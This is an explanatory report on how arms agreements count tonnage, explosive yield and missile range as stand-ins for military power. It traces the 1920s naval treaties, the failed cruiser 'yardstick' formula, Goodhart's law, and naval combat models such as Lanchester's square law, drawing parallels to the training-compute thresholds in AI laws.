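# Tonnage, Yield and Missile Range as Proxy Metrics for Military Power

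## Why arms agreements count numbers instead of power

States that sign arms agreements worry about fighting power, meaning what the other side's forces could do in a war. But the agreements limit things an official can count or measure, such as the weight of warships, the energy of a nuclear explosion, or how far a missile can carry a given load. Each of these is a *proxy metric*, a quantity that stands in for something important that is hard to measure. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have borrowed this approach for artificial intelligence, identifying the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

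Limiting numbers works only while they roughly track military power, and often they don't. Negotiators accept this risk because limiting power itself is nearly impossible.

### Why nobody can write power into a treaty

A force's power depends on the opponent, the place and the kind of war. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, objected even to the statement that US forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960. Other countries had been arming too, so its meaning was unclear. He was not sure that countries could be ranked by power at all, since A might be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C. This is a problem for arms control because a treaty that gives each party a total in the same unit puts them all on one scale.

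Distance matters as much as size. Marshall described an attempt to map how far from home the United States and China could each supply a fixed number of units over existing transport routes. The two were equal well inside the Asian continent, even in terrain as difficult as India's northern borders, which most people did not expect. A table of divisions and aircraft would not have shown this. Adding up an alliance's forces also gives a total that no single commander could use, because the members' armies differ in training and support, and the countries may have different aims in the same war.

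Military power also depends on soldiers and the people who direct them. Marshall's example was the German attack of 1940, which overwhelmed French and British forces that were equal in numbers and equipment. He complained that analysts' calculations assumed equal skill on both sides, while real wars involved "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning". Stephen Biddle made a similar point decades later in a 2004 book on land warfare. According to the review *Military Power* (2005), Biddle argued that how an army uses its forces matters as much in deciding battles as their size or the sophistication of their weapons.

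An arms agreement could not enforce a limit on the skill of a country's staff officers, and inspectors could not verify one. Exercises and simulations test parts of a force under assumptions that somebody has to choose. The only full test is a war, which the agreement is supposed to prevent.

### What a number offers instead

A count has practical advantages over an estimate of power, and a 2025 California law on advanced AI models lists some of them. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review its definitions every year. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Tonnage and yield meet these criteria tolerably well, while power meets them badly.

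Marshall took a less flattering view of why negotiators like numbers. He noticed that disarmament plans nearly always gave both sides the same forces, which he attributed partly to a sense of fairness and partly to a wish to "sidestep all the difficulties of a thorough military analysis". At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to watch missiles and bombers, while the Soviet side wanted to watch ground forces in Central Europe. Nobody proposed the obvious trade of letting each side watch whatever it feared most, and Marshall blamed the habit of treating symmetrical arrangements as the only proper goal.

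Counting numbers probably both makes agreement possible and lets the parties put off an argument about what their forces are worth. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, was unusually open about this bargain when he addressed the Washington naval conference on 12 November 1921. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he cited the advice of American naval experts that the tonnage of capital ships, the heaviest gun-armed warships, "may fairly be taken to measure the relative strength of navies". He reasoned that a navy's smaller fighting ships ought to stay in reasonable proportion to its big ones. The proxy therefore depended on the assumption that navies would keep this proportion. A week later, The Spectator (1921) reported that Admiral Baron Kato, speaking for Japan, accepted the plan in principle but wanted changes to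 tonnage as a measure of naval strength.

Four instruments, spread over a century, show how far the device has travelled.

| Instrument | What worried its makers | What they counted | Where they drew the line | Cap or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Strength at sea | Tons of warship | A total for each navy | Cap |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | More powerful nuclear weapons | Kilotons released in an underground test | 150 kilotons | Cap |
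| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 (an export guideline, not a treaty) | The spread of missiles, above all those that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | Kilometres of range and kilograms of payload | 300 km with 500 kg | Trigger |
| AI laws of the 2020s | Dangerous capabilities in AI models | FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) used in training | 10^25 in the EU, 10^26 in California | Trigger |

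A *cap* forbids exceeding a number, while a *trigger* permits it but attaches duties or scrutiny. The five navies of the Washington treaty accepted caps, so most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The AI laws contain triggers. A company may train a model of any size, but in California the developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report on it at release.

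The missile guideline is harder to classify as a cap or a trigger. Partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) aim to restrict the spread of systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but they have not agreed to stop building such missiles themselves. The threshold is a trigger for export restraint, though it may seem much like a cap to a would-be buyer.

A metric has to be better if it sets a cap than if it triggers further obligations. A cap based on a poor proxy forbids harmless things and permits dangerous ones, and both mistakes are serious. A trigger that catches a harmless AI model only creates some paperwork for its developer, so lawmakers can accept a cruder measure. Because a dangerous model could still fall below the threshold, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, whatever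 its training compute.

Agreeing on how to verify a limit can also take longer than agreeing on the limit itself. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 and ratified it in December 1990. In between, they had to agree on how each would verify the other's tests, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) explains.

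### Drift and Goodhart's law

The gap between a proxy metric and the power it was chosen to track tends to grow, which this report calls *drift*. The EU's legislators expected drift when they wrote the AI Act. In its preamble, on the European Commission's page *Recital 111*, they describe training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and say that the compute threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. A good many treaty texts contain no such admission that their metrics are approximations.

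A number can drift away from power without any law, because engineers keep finding better ways to train a model or build a gun. But limiting the number gives people a new reason to separate it from power, an effect usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. His version, written in 1975, was a technical point about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his warning that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The best-known wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997). She wrote that once people turn a measure into a target, it "ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*).

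Strathern's sentence is easier to remember but somewhat too strong. Measures that become targets usually get worse gradually, at a rate that depends on the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms, the first of which requires no bad behaviour. Suppose a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, which equals G plus random error. Selecting the cases with the highest M will pick up some where G is high and some where the error is high, so on average the selected cases will have less G than their M suggests. Only a perfect metric avoids this. For instance, some AI models will exceed a compute threshold because their developers used the computers wastefully.

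Regulating a metric can also weaken its link to what it measures. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. Enough windmills slow the wind, so the model no longer holds. A tonnage limit can similarly make tonnage a less reliable measure of naval power. It makes each permitted ton scarce, so naval architects will design ships differently than they did when tonnage was unlimited.

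Arms agreements are a hard case because the people under the limit have goals directly opposed to those of the people relying on it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the adversarial variety of Goodhart's law. In their set-up, the regulator favours high values of the metric. Under an arms cap, the builder instead wants as much military power as possible while keeping the metric at the permitted figure, and has engineers to work out how.

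### Four ways a number goes wrong

Those mechanisms explain why a proxy fails. Observers of an agreement see the results, which can usefully be sorted by what an inspector would find. For example, two invented neighbours, Northland and Southland, agree that each may keep 100 field guns along their shared border. Each gun fires two shells a minute, so each side can fire 200 a minute.

*Mismeasurement* means that the reported number is wrong, through lying or honest error. Northland might declare 100 guns on the border and hide another 20 in repair sheds that the inspectors never enter. An honest error could come from a dispute over whether a gun without its wheels counts as a gun.

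With *more power per unit*, the count stays correct but firepower rises. Suppose both countries fit their guns with a new loading mechanism that lets crews fire six shells a minute instead of two. Each side still has 100 guns, but together they now fire 600 shells a minute, as many as 300 of the old guns. If the negotiators notice, they can fix this fairly easily by lowering the limit to 33 guns each, which would bring firepower back to about where it started.

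*An uncounted factor* is something the agreement left out that later becomes decisive. Suppose each side still has 100 of the old guns, but Southland runs telephone lines to observers on the hills. One in ten of its shells now hits its target, against one in fifty for Northland, so Southland scores 20 hits a minute and Northland 4. Leaving accuracy out made no difference at the signing, when neither side had observers. Now no equal limit on guns can restore the balance, because Southland would score five times as many hits whether each side had 100 guns or ten.

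The last is *power moving elsewhere*. Northland keeps its 100 guns and uses the money it would have spent on more to buy 200 mortars, which the agreement does not mention. Northland passes every inspection. The gun count is still accurate, but guns are now the smaller part of what Northland could fire across the border.

Only the false declaration breaks the agreement, and some of the other changes would have happened without one. The categories overlap, since Southland's observers do, in a sense, get more out of each gun. A workable rule is to separate improvements to the counted object, such as a better loading mechanism, from improvements outside it, such as a telephone line to a hilltop. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Mismeasurement calls for better inspection, and more power per unit calls for a lower limit. The other two call for a longer list of things to count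 or a different measure altogether.

### The steps of setting a limit

Whoever has to write a limit of this kind, or judge one that others wrote, faces much the same work whatever the weapon.

1. Choose what to count. In the 1920s naval powers argued over tons and guns, and in 1929 over a "yardstick" that would combine them.
2. Test the measure, by asking how much fighting power one more unit buys. For warships that means finding out what a ton was worth.
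3. Define the number tightly enough that two hostile readers get the same figure. The naval treaties needed a definition of a ship's weight, and the missile guideline needs range and payload defined together.
4. Check the number from outside, as seismologists did for nuclear tests.
5. Watch for drift. Designers build weapons that sit just under the limit. Accuracy can come to matter more than yield, and naval power can shift from battleships to carriers and submarines.
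6. Decide whether to repair the number, supplement it or replace it.

Likewise, before lawmakers can tell whether a training compute threshold needs revising, they have to specify which operations count as training and check how well the total tracks what AI models can do.

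## Choosing what to count: tonnage, guns and the 1929 "yardstick"

A number has to do several jobs at once to be of use in an arms agreement:

- It tracks power, so the side with more of it is usually the stronger side.
- Builders know it before they finish the weapon. A government would rather learn from the drawings that a ship breaks the limit than find out after paying for it.
- Other countries can see it.
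- It is hard to disguise.
- The parties can agree on it, meaning both the figure and the idea that this is the right thing to count.

Speed and armour matter a great deal in a sea fight, but they are hard to count. A navy learns a ship's true speed only at its trials, and much of the armour is inside the hull, where no foreign attaché can measure it. Gun calibre is easier to check because the guns are on deck. Displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, also works fairly well, since the designer fixes it early and an outsider can estimate it roughly from the ship's length, width and depth in the water. But displacement is only loosely related to power, and the naval powers spent much of the 1920s trying to make it a closer measure that they could all still accept.

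### "Existing strength" in 1921

In the summer of 1921, after President Harding had invited the other powers to Washington, Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Roosevelt Jr. asked the General Board what counted as a "naval unit" and what share of naval strength each country should have. The Board was a panel of senior officers that advised the Navy's civilian head. Two weeks later Hughes asked for a "yardstick", a term used again in 1929. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that the Board treated capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power. It wanted the three big navies to keep completing ships until Britain and the United States had 1,000,000 tons each and Japan had 600,000.

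Hughes preferred a plan by Roosevelt and William Pratt, a captain on the Board, which they called "stop now". All the navies would halt construction at once and scrap ships until their totals were about half as large as the Board's. Each navy's share would depend on its existing strength. The American delegation explained afterwards that if each country argued from its needs and ambitions, the talks would never end.

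Counting existing ships also meant the conference did not have to estimate what each country could build in future. That helped Japan, which was allowed 60% of America's tonnage although, as Somogyi and Blanton point out, its economy was only 18% the size of America's.

The two sides also disagreed about how to count existing strength. The Americans gave unfinished ships partial credit based on how complete they were, while the Japanese argued that only ships able to fight should count. Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70% of either rival's tonnage to win in the western Pacific. The Americans had broken the Japanese diplomatic codes, and according to a U.S. Naval Institute history, the decoded cables confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would need in order to settle. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on new bases and fortifications across much of the western Pacific.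 The 5:5:3 ratio for Britain, the United States and Japan therefore came partly from a count of ships and partly from a bargain over Pacific bases, which tonnage does not measure. It was also the ratio American admirals had wanted all along, because they thought they might have to fight Britain in the Atlantic and Japan in the Pacific.

Histories give the American and British total as either 500,000 or 525,000 tons. Hughes proposed 500,000, with 300,000 for Japan. Britain had stopped building earlier and had older ships, so it would have kept about 600,000 tons until replacements brought it down. Article IV of the signed treaty sets 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A US Navy summary on Shipscribe gives the same American figure. (Braisted prints 535,000, presumably a slip, since 315,000 is three-fifths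 of 525,000.)

The extra 25,000 tons came from bargaining over particular ships. Hughes's scrapping list included the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which had entered service a few weeks before and which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. Japan kept the ship and scrapped an older one. In return, the United States finished two nearly complete battleships, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. The treaty listed 18 American ships totaling 500,650 tons. Adding two of 32,600 tons each and scrapping two of 20,000 tons each brought the fleet to 525,850 tons.

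Tonnage tracked gunpower well in the fleets that resulted. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* puts the weight of shell each fleet could fire with one shot from every heavy gun at about 135 tons for the United States, 143 for Britain and 77 for Japan, or roughly 5 : 5.3 : 2.9. The match was probably close because the ships were much alike, all slow-firing, big-gun vessels built for the same kind of battle.

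### Where 35,000 and 10,000 tons came from

Under a limit on total tonnage alone, a navy with 525,000 tons could have built ten ships of 52,500 tons, each far larger than anything afloat, and navies would have competed on size instead of numbers. The treaty therefore capped every new capital ship at 35,000 tons, with guns no larger than 16 inches. The cap was a little above the newest ships that Japan and the United States kept, the *Nagato* at 33,800 tons and the *Maryland* at 32,600, so neither had to accept replacements smaller than its best existing ships. Only Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, exceeded it. The total allowances were also exact multiples of the cap, equal to fifteen ships each for Britain and the United States, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

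The same cap can restrict one navy more than another. In the late 1920s Britain proposed lowering the cap on battleships to 25,000 tons and 12-inch guns, and the U.S. Navy's General Board objected. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) gives the Board's reasons. The United States, unlike Britain, had few bases in the Pacific, so its battleships had to carry oil for more than 10,000 nautical miles and enough internal protection to survive damage far from a dockyard.

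Hughes had wanted total tonnage limits for smaller ships too, but Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the conference gave up on any total. Cruisers were limited only by the definition of a capital ship. A ship of more than 10,000 tons, or with a gun larger than 8 inches, counted as one and used up capital-ship tonnage. Somogyi and Blanton trace these limits to Britain's Hawkins class. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1939) lists those ships at about 9,800 tons with seven 7.5-inch guns, so the limits were just high enough to keep cruisers Britain already owned from counting as capital ships. The 10,000-ton figure was not based on a calculation of what a cruiser ought to weigh, but the big navies soon began building cruisers right up to it.

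### One total or several

Once limits on capital ships were settled, negotiators argued over how to limit other ships. France wanted each country to have a single tonnage total for its whole navy, which it could divide among ship types as it liked. Britain, the United States and Japan wanted a separate total for each type.

France had coasts on two seas, colonies to reach and a large army to pay for, so it wanted a single tonnage total that it could divide among the ships that suited its position and budget. These included submarines, and at Washington the French had led the opposition to a British attempt to ban them. Under a single total, however, a rival could not tell what it would face. A navy allowed 100,000 tons could build ten large cruisers or about seventy submarines of 1,400 tons, which were very different threats to Britain, since German submarines had nearly starved it in 1917.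 The American delegates defended separate totals for each type of ship as the simplest method, and argued that each navy could still design what it wanted within each type.

The French offered a compromise. Each navy would have one total tonnage, which the agreement would divide among types of ship, and a country could move an agreed percentage from one type to another. The Spectator's *Fresh Hope for Naval Disarmament* described this as expanding one category at the expense of another within a fixed total. In April 1929 the United States accepted the proposal as a basis for discussion.

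Separate totals did not solve the problem of cruisers, because there were two kinds of cruiser. The Americans wanted 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, which could cross the Pacific without refuelling. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, and wanted many smaller ships with 6-inch guns. When the three largest navies met at Geneva in 1927, Time reported that the British and American delegates could agree on a cruiser total but not on how to divide it among ships of various sizes. A ton of one kind of cruiser was not clearly equivalent to a ton of the other, so the next idea was to work out a rate for converting between them.

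### The formula in the President's safe

In February 1929 Hilary Jones, a retired admiral and former Geneva delegate, suggested that a formula might express the worth of a cruiser with 6-inch guns as a fraction of that of a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. On 22 April Hugh Gibson, an American ambassador, told the League of Nations' disarmament commission that his government would consider a method for comparing ships based on age, displacement and gun calibre. The next day President Herbert Hoover told reporters on background that tonnage was only one of five or six factors and did "not represent the fighting strength of ships" (Hoover 1929, *The President's News Conference*).

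Gibson also told Robert Craigie, of the British Foreign Office, that a yardstick was ready in the President's safe. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, finds no justification for this claim. According to *Time*, neither Britain nor Japan asked to see the formula before the commission adjourned. This probably spared Gibson some embarrassment. In June he had to tell Craigie that the President had sent it back to the Navy Department for revision.

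Officials then tried to write one. The General Board doubted that anybody could compute a warship's combat value and advised that any formula should use only displacement and age. Jones, whom Hoover consulted separately, proposed

E = D × A × G

where E is the ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for guns. A new ship has A = 1.00 and loses 0.02 a year, so a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life still counts for 60% of its tonnage. An 8-inch gun has G = 1.00. Jones gave the 6-inch gun 0.96, because crews loaded it by hand and fired it faster, so that it delivered the same weight of shell and did as much damage at normal battle ranges.

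On 1 August the Board submitted its own version, E = D × A, with the age factor A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K, where n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant from a table. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, which makes K equal to 972. On this curve a ship keeps more of its value than under Jones's rule until it is about fifteen, then loses it faster.

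Under Jones's formula, a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns is worth 10,000 and a ten-year-old 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns is worth 7,000 × 0.80 × 0.96, or about 5,380, so a navy would need 1.9 of the light ships to match the heavy one. Under the Board's formula, the light ship is worth 7,000 × 0.86, or 6,020, and the navy would need 1.7. By plain tonnage, it would need 1.4.

The gun factor could have changed the result much more. Price reports that Pratt, by then an admiral, relied on rates of fire of nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. A shell's weight is roughly proportional to the cube of its calibre, so a 6-inch shell weighs about 42% as much as an 8-inch one, but at three times the rate of fire the 6-inch gun fires a greater weight of shell per minute. The table keeps Jones's age factor and changes only the gun factor, G. The row with his own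 estimate is historical, and the others are illustrations.

| Basis for valuing the 6-inch gun | G | Value of the light cruiser | Light cruisers equal to one heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one shell | 0.42 | 2,360 | 4.2 |
| Width of the bore | 0.75 | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| Jones's estimate | 0.96 | 5,380 | 1.9 |
| Weight of shell fired per minute | 1.27 | 7,090 | 1.4 |

Which row is right depends on the battle. The weight of a single shell matters most against armour or at ranges the smaller gun cannot reach, while the weight fired per minute matters most in a short-range fight with an unarmoured raider.

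### Why no formula emerged

Each government also stood to gain from a formula that gave its own ships a low score, since a limit would then allow it more of them. American admirals who insisted that the fleet needed 8-inch cruisers had a reason to accept that the 8-inch gun was barely better than the 6-inch. Jones may have believed his 0.96. But Ramsay MacDonald, the British Prime Minister, complained in August that under the American figures, a lead of eight 8-inch cruisers and ten smaller ones counted for only about a tenth of the fleet's strength. He asked to see the formula behind them, but the Americans did not disclose their values.

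Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, tried simpler versions of the yardstick. One valued a ton of light cruiser at 90% of a ton of destroyer, and a ton of heavy cruiser at 90% of a ton of light cruiser. Hall's worked example reverses these weights, so it is unclear which ship Stimson meant to favour. The Board rejected this version because the ship types did different jobs.

On 11 July the U.S. State Department (1929) proposed to MacDonald that displacement, guns and age should be the only factors in the yardstick. It left out protection and speed as "entirely relative" to the others, and it did not expect "a mathematical nicety". Later that month it suggested taking the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard, which would leave only the discounts for age and calibre to settle. This was a sensible way to narrow the dispute, but the governments never agreed on either discount.

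On 27 June, Gibson had already suggested to Craigie that they could manage without them. Each side could state the smallest fleet it would accept, the two fleets could count as equal, and the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result". Hall concludes that the formula was becoming a public relations exercise.

The yardstick had one real trial, on 11 September, when Hoover called the General Board to the White House to answer a British proposal for 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. The Board wanted the same tonnage: 21 heavy cruisers, the ten light cruisers the Navy already had, and eight new light ones. Hoover told the Board's secretary to apply the yardstick. Counting displacement and age cut the eight new ships to five, because the American fleet would be newer than the British one. Adding guns cut the five to 4.5, which Hoover rounded down to four. The Board's members protested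 that they had only checked his arithmetic and had never accepted four as parity. That evening they settled on five, for a total of about 315,000 tons.

By then the two governments disagreed only over whether three of the American cruisers would carry 8-inch or 6-inch guns. MacDonald resisted the 8-inch guns because of Japan, not because of how British and American ships compared. Japan was asking for 70% of the American figure. If the Americans had 23 heavy cruisers, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain's 15. If they had 18, Japan could claim 12 or 13. The yardstick was a formula for parity between the British and American navies, so it could not settle Japan's claim.

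### What London settled on

The London conference of 1930 dropped the formula and split cruisers into two classes by gun calibre, with a tonnage limit for each. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty.

| | Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons | 323,500 tons |
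| British Empire | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons | 339,000 tons |
| Japan | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons | 208,850 tons |

One article of the treaty retained an exchange rate. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it exchanged all three, its cruiser total would be 150,000 + 143,500 + 45,498, or 338,998 tons, against Britain's 339,000. The negotiators evidently chose the result first and worked back to the rate, much as Gibson had said they could. The rate made a ton of heavy cruiser worth about 1.5 tons of light cruiser, compared with 1.04 for new ships in Jones's formula.

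Braisted records that when Stimson said at London that the yardstick was futile, Jones replied that he had meant it only for particular building programmes at a particular time. The General Board had raised a more general objection in 1929. It considered tonnage by type of ship the most dependable measure and age still easy to understand, but it ranked a formula combining tonnage, age and guns last because the result depended on the values people chose to put in.

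Each factor made the formula a fuller description of a cruiser but gave the governments another number to dispute. Two reasonable age rules differed by six points for a ten-year-old ship, and reasonable gun factors differed threefold. Adding a factor also helps only if it is weighted roughly correctly. If the weight of shell fired per minute decided cruiser actions, then plain tonnage, which equated 1.4 light ships with one heavy ship, was almost exactly correct, and a formula that scored guns by bore width would have been much worse.

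If the ships within each class are similar, separate limits for each class avoid the need for weights that set how many light cruisers equal one heavy cruiser. But negotiators then have to define the boundaries of each class, and designers can build right up to them.

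## Testing the measure: what a ton of warship buys

A tonnage limit, whether for a whole navy or for one class of ship, is based on the assumption that a ton provides about the same fighting power in every navy. To test that, this section looks first at how designers use their tonnage, then at how much that tonnage contributes in battle.

### How a battleship spends its weight

Under a fixed tonnage, each extra ton of armour has to come out of the guns, the engines or the hull. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) quotes the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who wrote in 1911, "You cannot have everything". The German battleship *Bismarck*, which entered service in 1940, shows how one design team divided the total. The weights, in metric tons, come from the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Weights*.

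| Part of the ship | Metric tons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Armour, including the turrets' | 19,082 | 43% |
| Hull and fittings | 11,902 | 27% |
| Guns, mountings and rangefinders | 4,744 | 11% |
| Engines and other machinery | 4,445 | 10% |
| Ammunition | 1,490 | 3% |
| Crew, stores, water and the rest | 2,315 | 5% |
| Standard displacement | 43,978 | |

The guns' share is typical of battleships, for which Naval Gazing (2018) puts armament at 10% to 15% of displacement. Other shares depended on where a navy expected to fight. The Americans needed range for the Pacific, while the Germans had designed their earlier battleships for the North Sea and could save weight on endurance.

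Tons are more useful in a larger ship in one respect, because a given armour thickness or speed takes a smaller share of the weight. If a designer enlarges a ship by a factor k in length, width and depth, its weight grows by k³, but the area that needs armour grows only by k². Armour that keeps the same share of the weight can therefore be k times as thick. Doubling the displacement makes k equal to 1.26, so the armour can be about a quarter thicker. The engine power needed for a given speed grows only as about the two-thirds power of displacement, so a ship twice as heavy needs about 1.6 times the engine power, and its engines take up a smaller share of the weight.

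By the same calculation, a *Bismarck* scaled down to the treaty's 35,000 tons would have a side belt 298 mm thick instead of 320 mm. To keep its speed, it would also need about 260 tons more machinery than its proportional share. If that weight came out of the armour, the belt would be about 293 mm thick. The thinner belt might matter little or a great deal, depending on whether it let through shells that the original would have stopped.

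Design can matter more than size. A table from the Churchill Archives Centre lists two British battleships launched in 1906. The *Dreadnought* displaced 8% more than the *Lord Nelson* but fired a 28% greater weight of shell, because it carried ten 12-inch guns while the older design carried four 12-inch and ten 9.2-inch guns. The *St Vincent*, three years later, was 1,350 tons heavier than the *Dreadnought* but fired no greater weight of shell.

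### From ships to battles: the square law

Comparing fleets requires a model of how ships destroy each other. The best known is Lanchester's square law, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. According to Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, Lieutenant J. V. Chase of the US Navy had already worked out a fuller version in 1902, for war games.

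Let fleet 1 have N₁ ships. Each lands f₁ hits a minute and can take s₁ hits before it stops fighting, a quantity Hughes calls *staying power*. Fleet 2 has N₂, f₂ and s₂. If every ship can fire at every enemy, and crews switch targets as soon as one is out of action, then:

- fleet 2 loses f₁N₁/s₂ ships a minute
- fleet 1 loses f₂N₂/s₁ ships a minute

Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that f₁s₁N₁² − f₂s₂N₂² stays constant throughout the battle. The fleet with the larger f × s × N² therefore wins. N is squared because extra ships add guns and also give the enemy more ships to sink.

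Under Lanchester's square law, a fleet's fighting strength is proportional to the square of its numbers, so the treaty's 5:3 ratio in tons is about 25:9 in fighting strength. If its fifteen American and nine Japanese battleships were identical and fought to the finish, the Americans would have √(15² − 9²), or 12, left. At the 70% ratio that Japan's planners wanted, the Americans would have about 10.7 left. Japan would lose either way, unless part of the American fleet was elsewhere or already sunk.

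Chase also asked whether a navy with a given weight of materials should build one ship or two. By his formula, a single ship has to be twice as strong in attack and twice as strong in defence as each of the two ships to match them together. He thought it might well carry twice the guns, but doubted that it would be twice as hard to disable.

Whether tonnage is a good measure depends on whether his doubt is justified. If every ship displaces D tons, a fleet of T tons has N = T/D ships. Suppose each ship's firepower f grows in proportion to D and its staying power s grows as D^q. Then the fleet's fighting strength, f × s × N², is proportional to T² × D^(q−1). If q is 1, D drops out and fighting strength depends only on total tonnage. If q is less than 1, the same tonnage gives more fighting strength when divided among smaller ships.

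| Staying power grows as | Hits a ship can take if its tonnage doubles | Single ship equal to two of 20,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage (q = 1) | 2 times as many | 40,000 tons |
| Tonnage to the two-thirds (q = 2/3) | 1.59 times | 46,000 tons |
| Cube root of tonnage (q = 1/3) | 1.26 times | 57,000 tons |

Hughes argues that the square law usually fits gun battles at sea, though not battles on land, where the defender uses the terrain.

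### The salvo model

The square law fits a steady exchange of shells, but torpedoes and missiles arrive in bunches, and defenders can shoot some missiles down. Hughes therefore built a model with three quantities for each ship: offensive power h, the number of well-aimed missiles it fires in a salvo; defensive power d, the number it stops; and staying power s. In one exchange:

- ships lost by fleet 2 = (h₁N₁ − d₂N₂) / s₂
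- ships lost by fleet 1 = (h₂N₂ − d₁N₁) / s₁

For example, one navy divides 16,000 tons among four ships and another divides the same tonnage between two. Each small ship fires three missiles, stops two and is put out of action by two hits. Each large ship fires six and stops four, but is put out of action by only three hits. Both fleets fire 12 missiles and stop 8, so 4 hit each fleet. The fleet of large ships loses 4/3 ships, or two-thirds of its strength, and the fleet of small ships loses 4/2, or half.

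In the next exchange, the remaining two-thirds of a large ship can fire only four missiles. The two surviving small ships stop all four and destroy it with their own six, winning with two ships left. If the large ships could take four hits each, the fleets would match exactly, as their tonnage suggests.

The model is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If each small ship had stopped three missiles instead of two, none would have hit. Hughes found that having more ships was the only consistent advantage, and that the relative value of the other attributes varied from case to case.

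Beall (1990), in *The development of a naval battle model and its validation*, ran a combined version of these models on fourteen historical battles and judged it "a fair representation of reality". But Beall gave the model the facts of each battle, including when each ship opened fire and how often it hit. Hughes concedes that without such facts, which a treaty negotiator does not have, no model can reproduce a battle, however detailed it is.

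### How many hits a ton absorbs

Damage records can help to estimate the exponent q. The US Naval War College already had an estimate in 1922, the year of the treaty. Carlson's *Staying Power* (2012) gives the college's war-game formula for a ship's "life", the number of penetrating 14-inch hits needed to sink it. The formula multiplied the cube root of tonnage by factors for construction and for how much of the ship was vital. It gave the 32,600-ton *Colorado* a life of 18.6 hits. The construction factor ran from 1.2 to 2.4, so a ship with the best construction could take as many hits as one with the worst construction and eight times the tonnage.

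In 1988 two midshipmen, Keith Brzozowsky and Robert Memmesheimer, compiled Second World War records of 78 sinkings and 98 cases of ships put out of action by bombs and torpedoes, for warships of 1,000 to 50,000 tons. Beall fitted a curve to their records and again found that the ordnance a ship can take rises with the cube root of its displacement. Hughes has used this result to argue for building small ships. *A Flotilla to Support a Strategy of Offshore Control* (2012), which he co-wrote, proposes a force of small missile boats partly because a 900-foot ship takes only three times the ordnance of a 300-foot one. The larger ship would displace roughly 27 times as much.

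The cube-root exponent may be too low. In *Historical Data in Modelling Warships Battle Damage Survival Probability*, Larham (2011), an analyst at BAE Systems, notes that Beall fitted the curve only to ships that were disabled, although ships that took hits and kept fighting are at least as informative. Beall's data included the *Warspite* at Jutland in 1916 but not the *Tiger*, which suffered comparable damage there. Beall also mixed armoured and unarmoured ships. Larham expects the exponent, q, to be 1 if disabling a ship means wrecking its volume, 2/3 if it means wrecking an area such as a flight deck, and 1/3 if only length matters.

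Larham's own model gives the chance that a ship is disabled as

P = 1 − exp(−k × v^a / D^b)

where v is the weight of explosive that hit, D is the displacement, and k, a and b are constants to fit. The explosive needed for an even chance then grows as D^(b/a), so q = b/a. For aircraft carriers bombed in the Pacific the best fit was about 0.7. For British cruisers hit by torpedoes, where the outcome was sinking, it was 1.33. Adding two fast minelayers to the cruisers brought it down to 0.66, and adding British carriers brought it down to 0.32, largely because a single torpedo sank the *Ark Royal*. Larham concluded that both sets of data fit anything from a cube root to a straight line. A blog post from the same year, *Staying Power Models and Naval Wargames* (2011), is bolder, calling it a robust finding that staying power grows more slowly than displacement.

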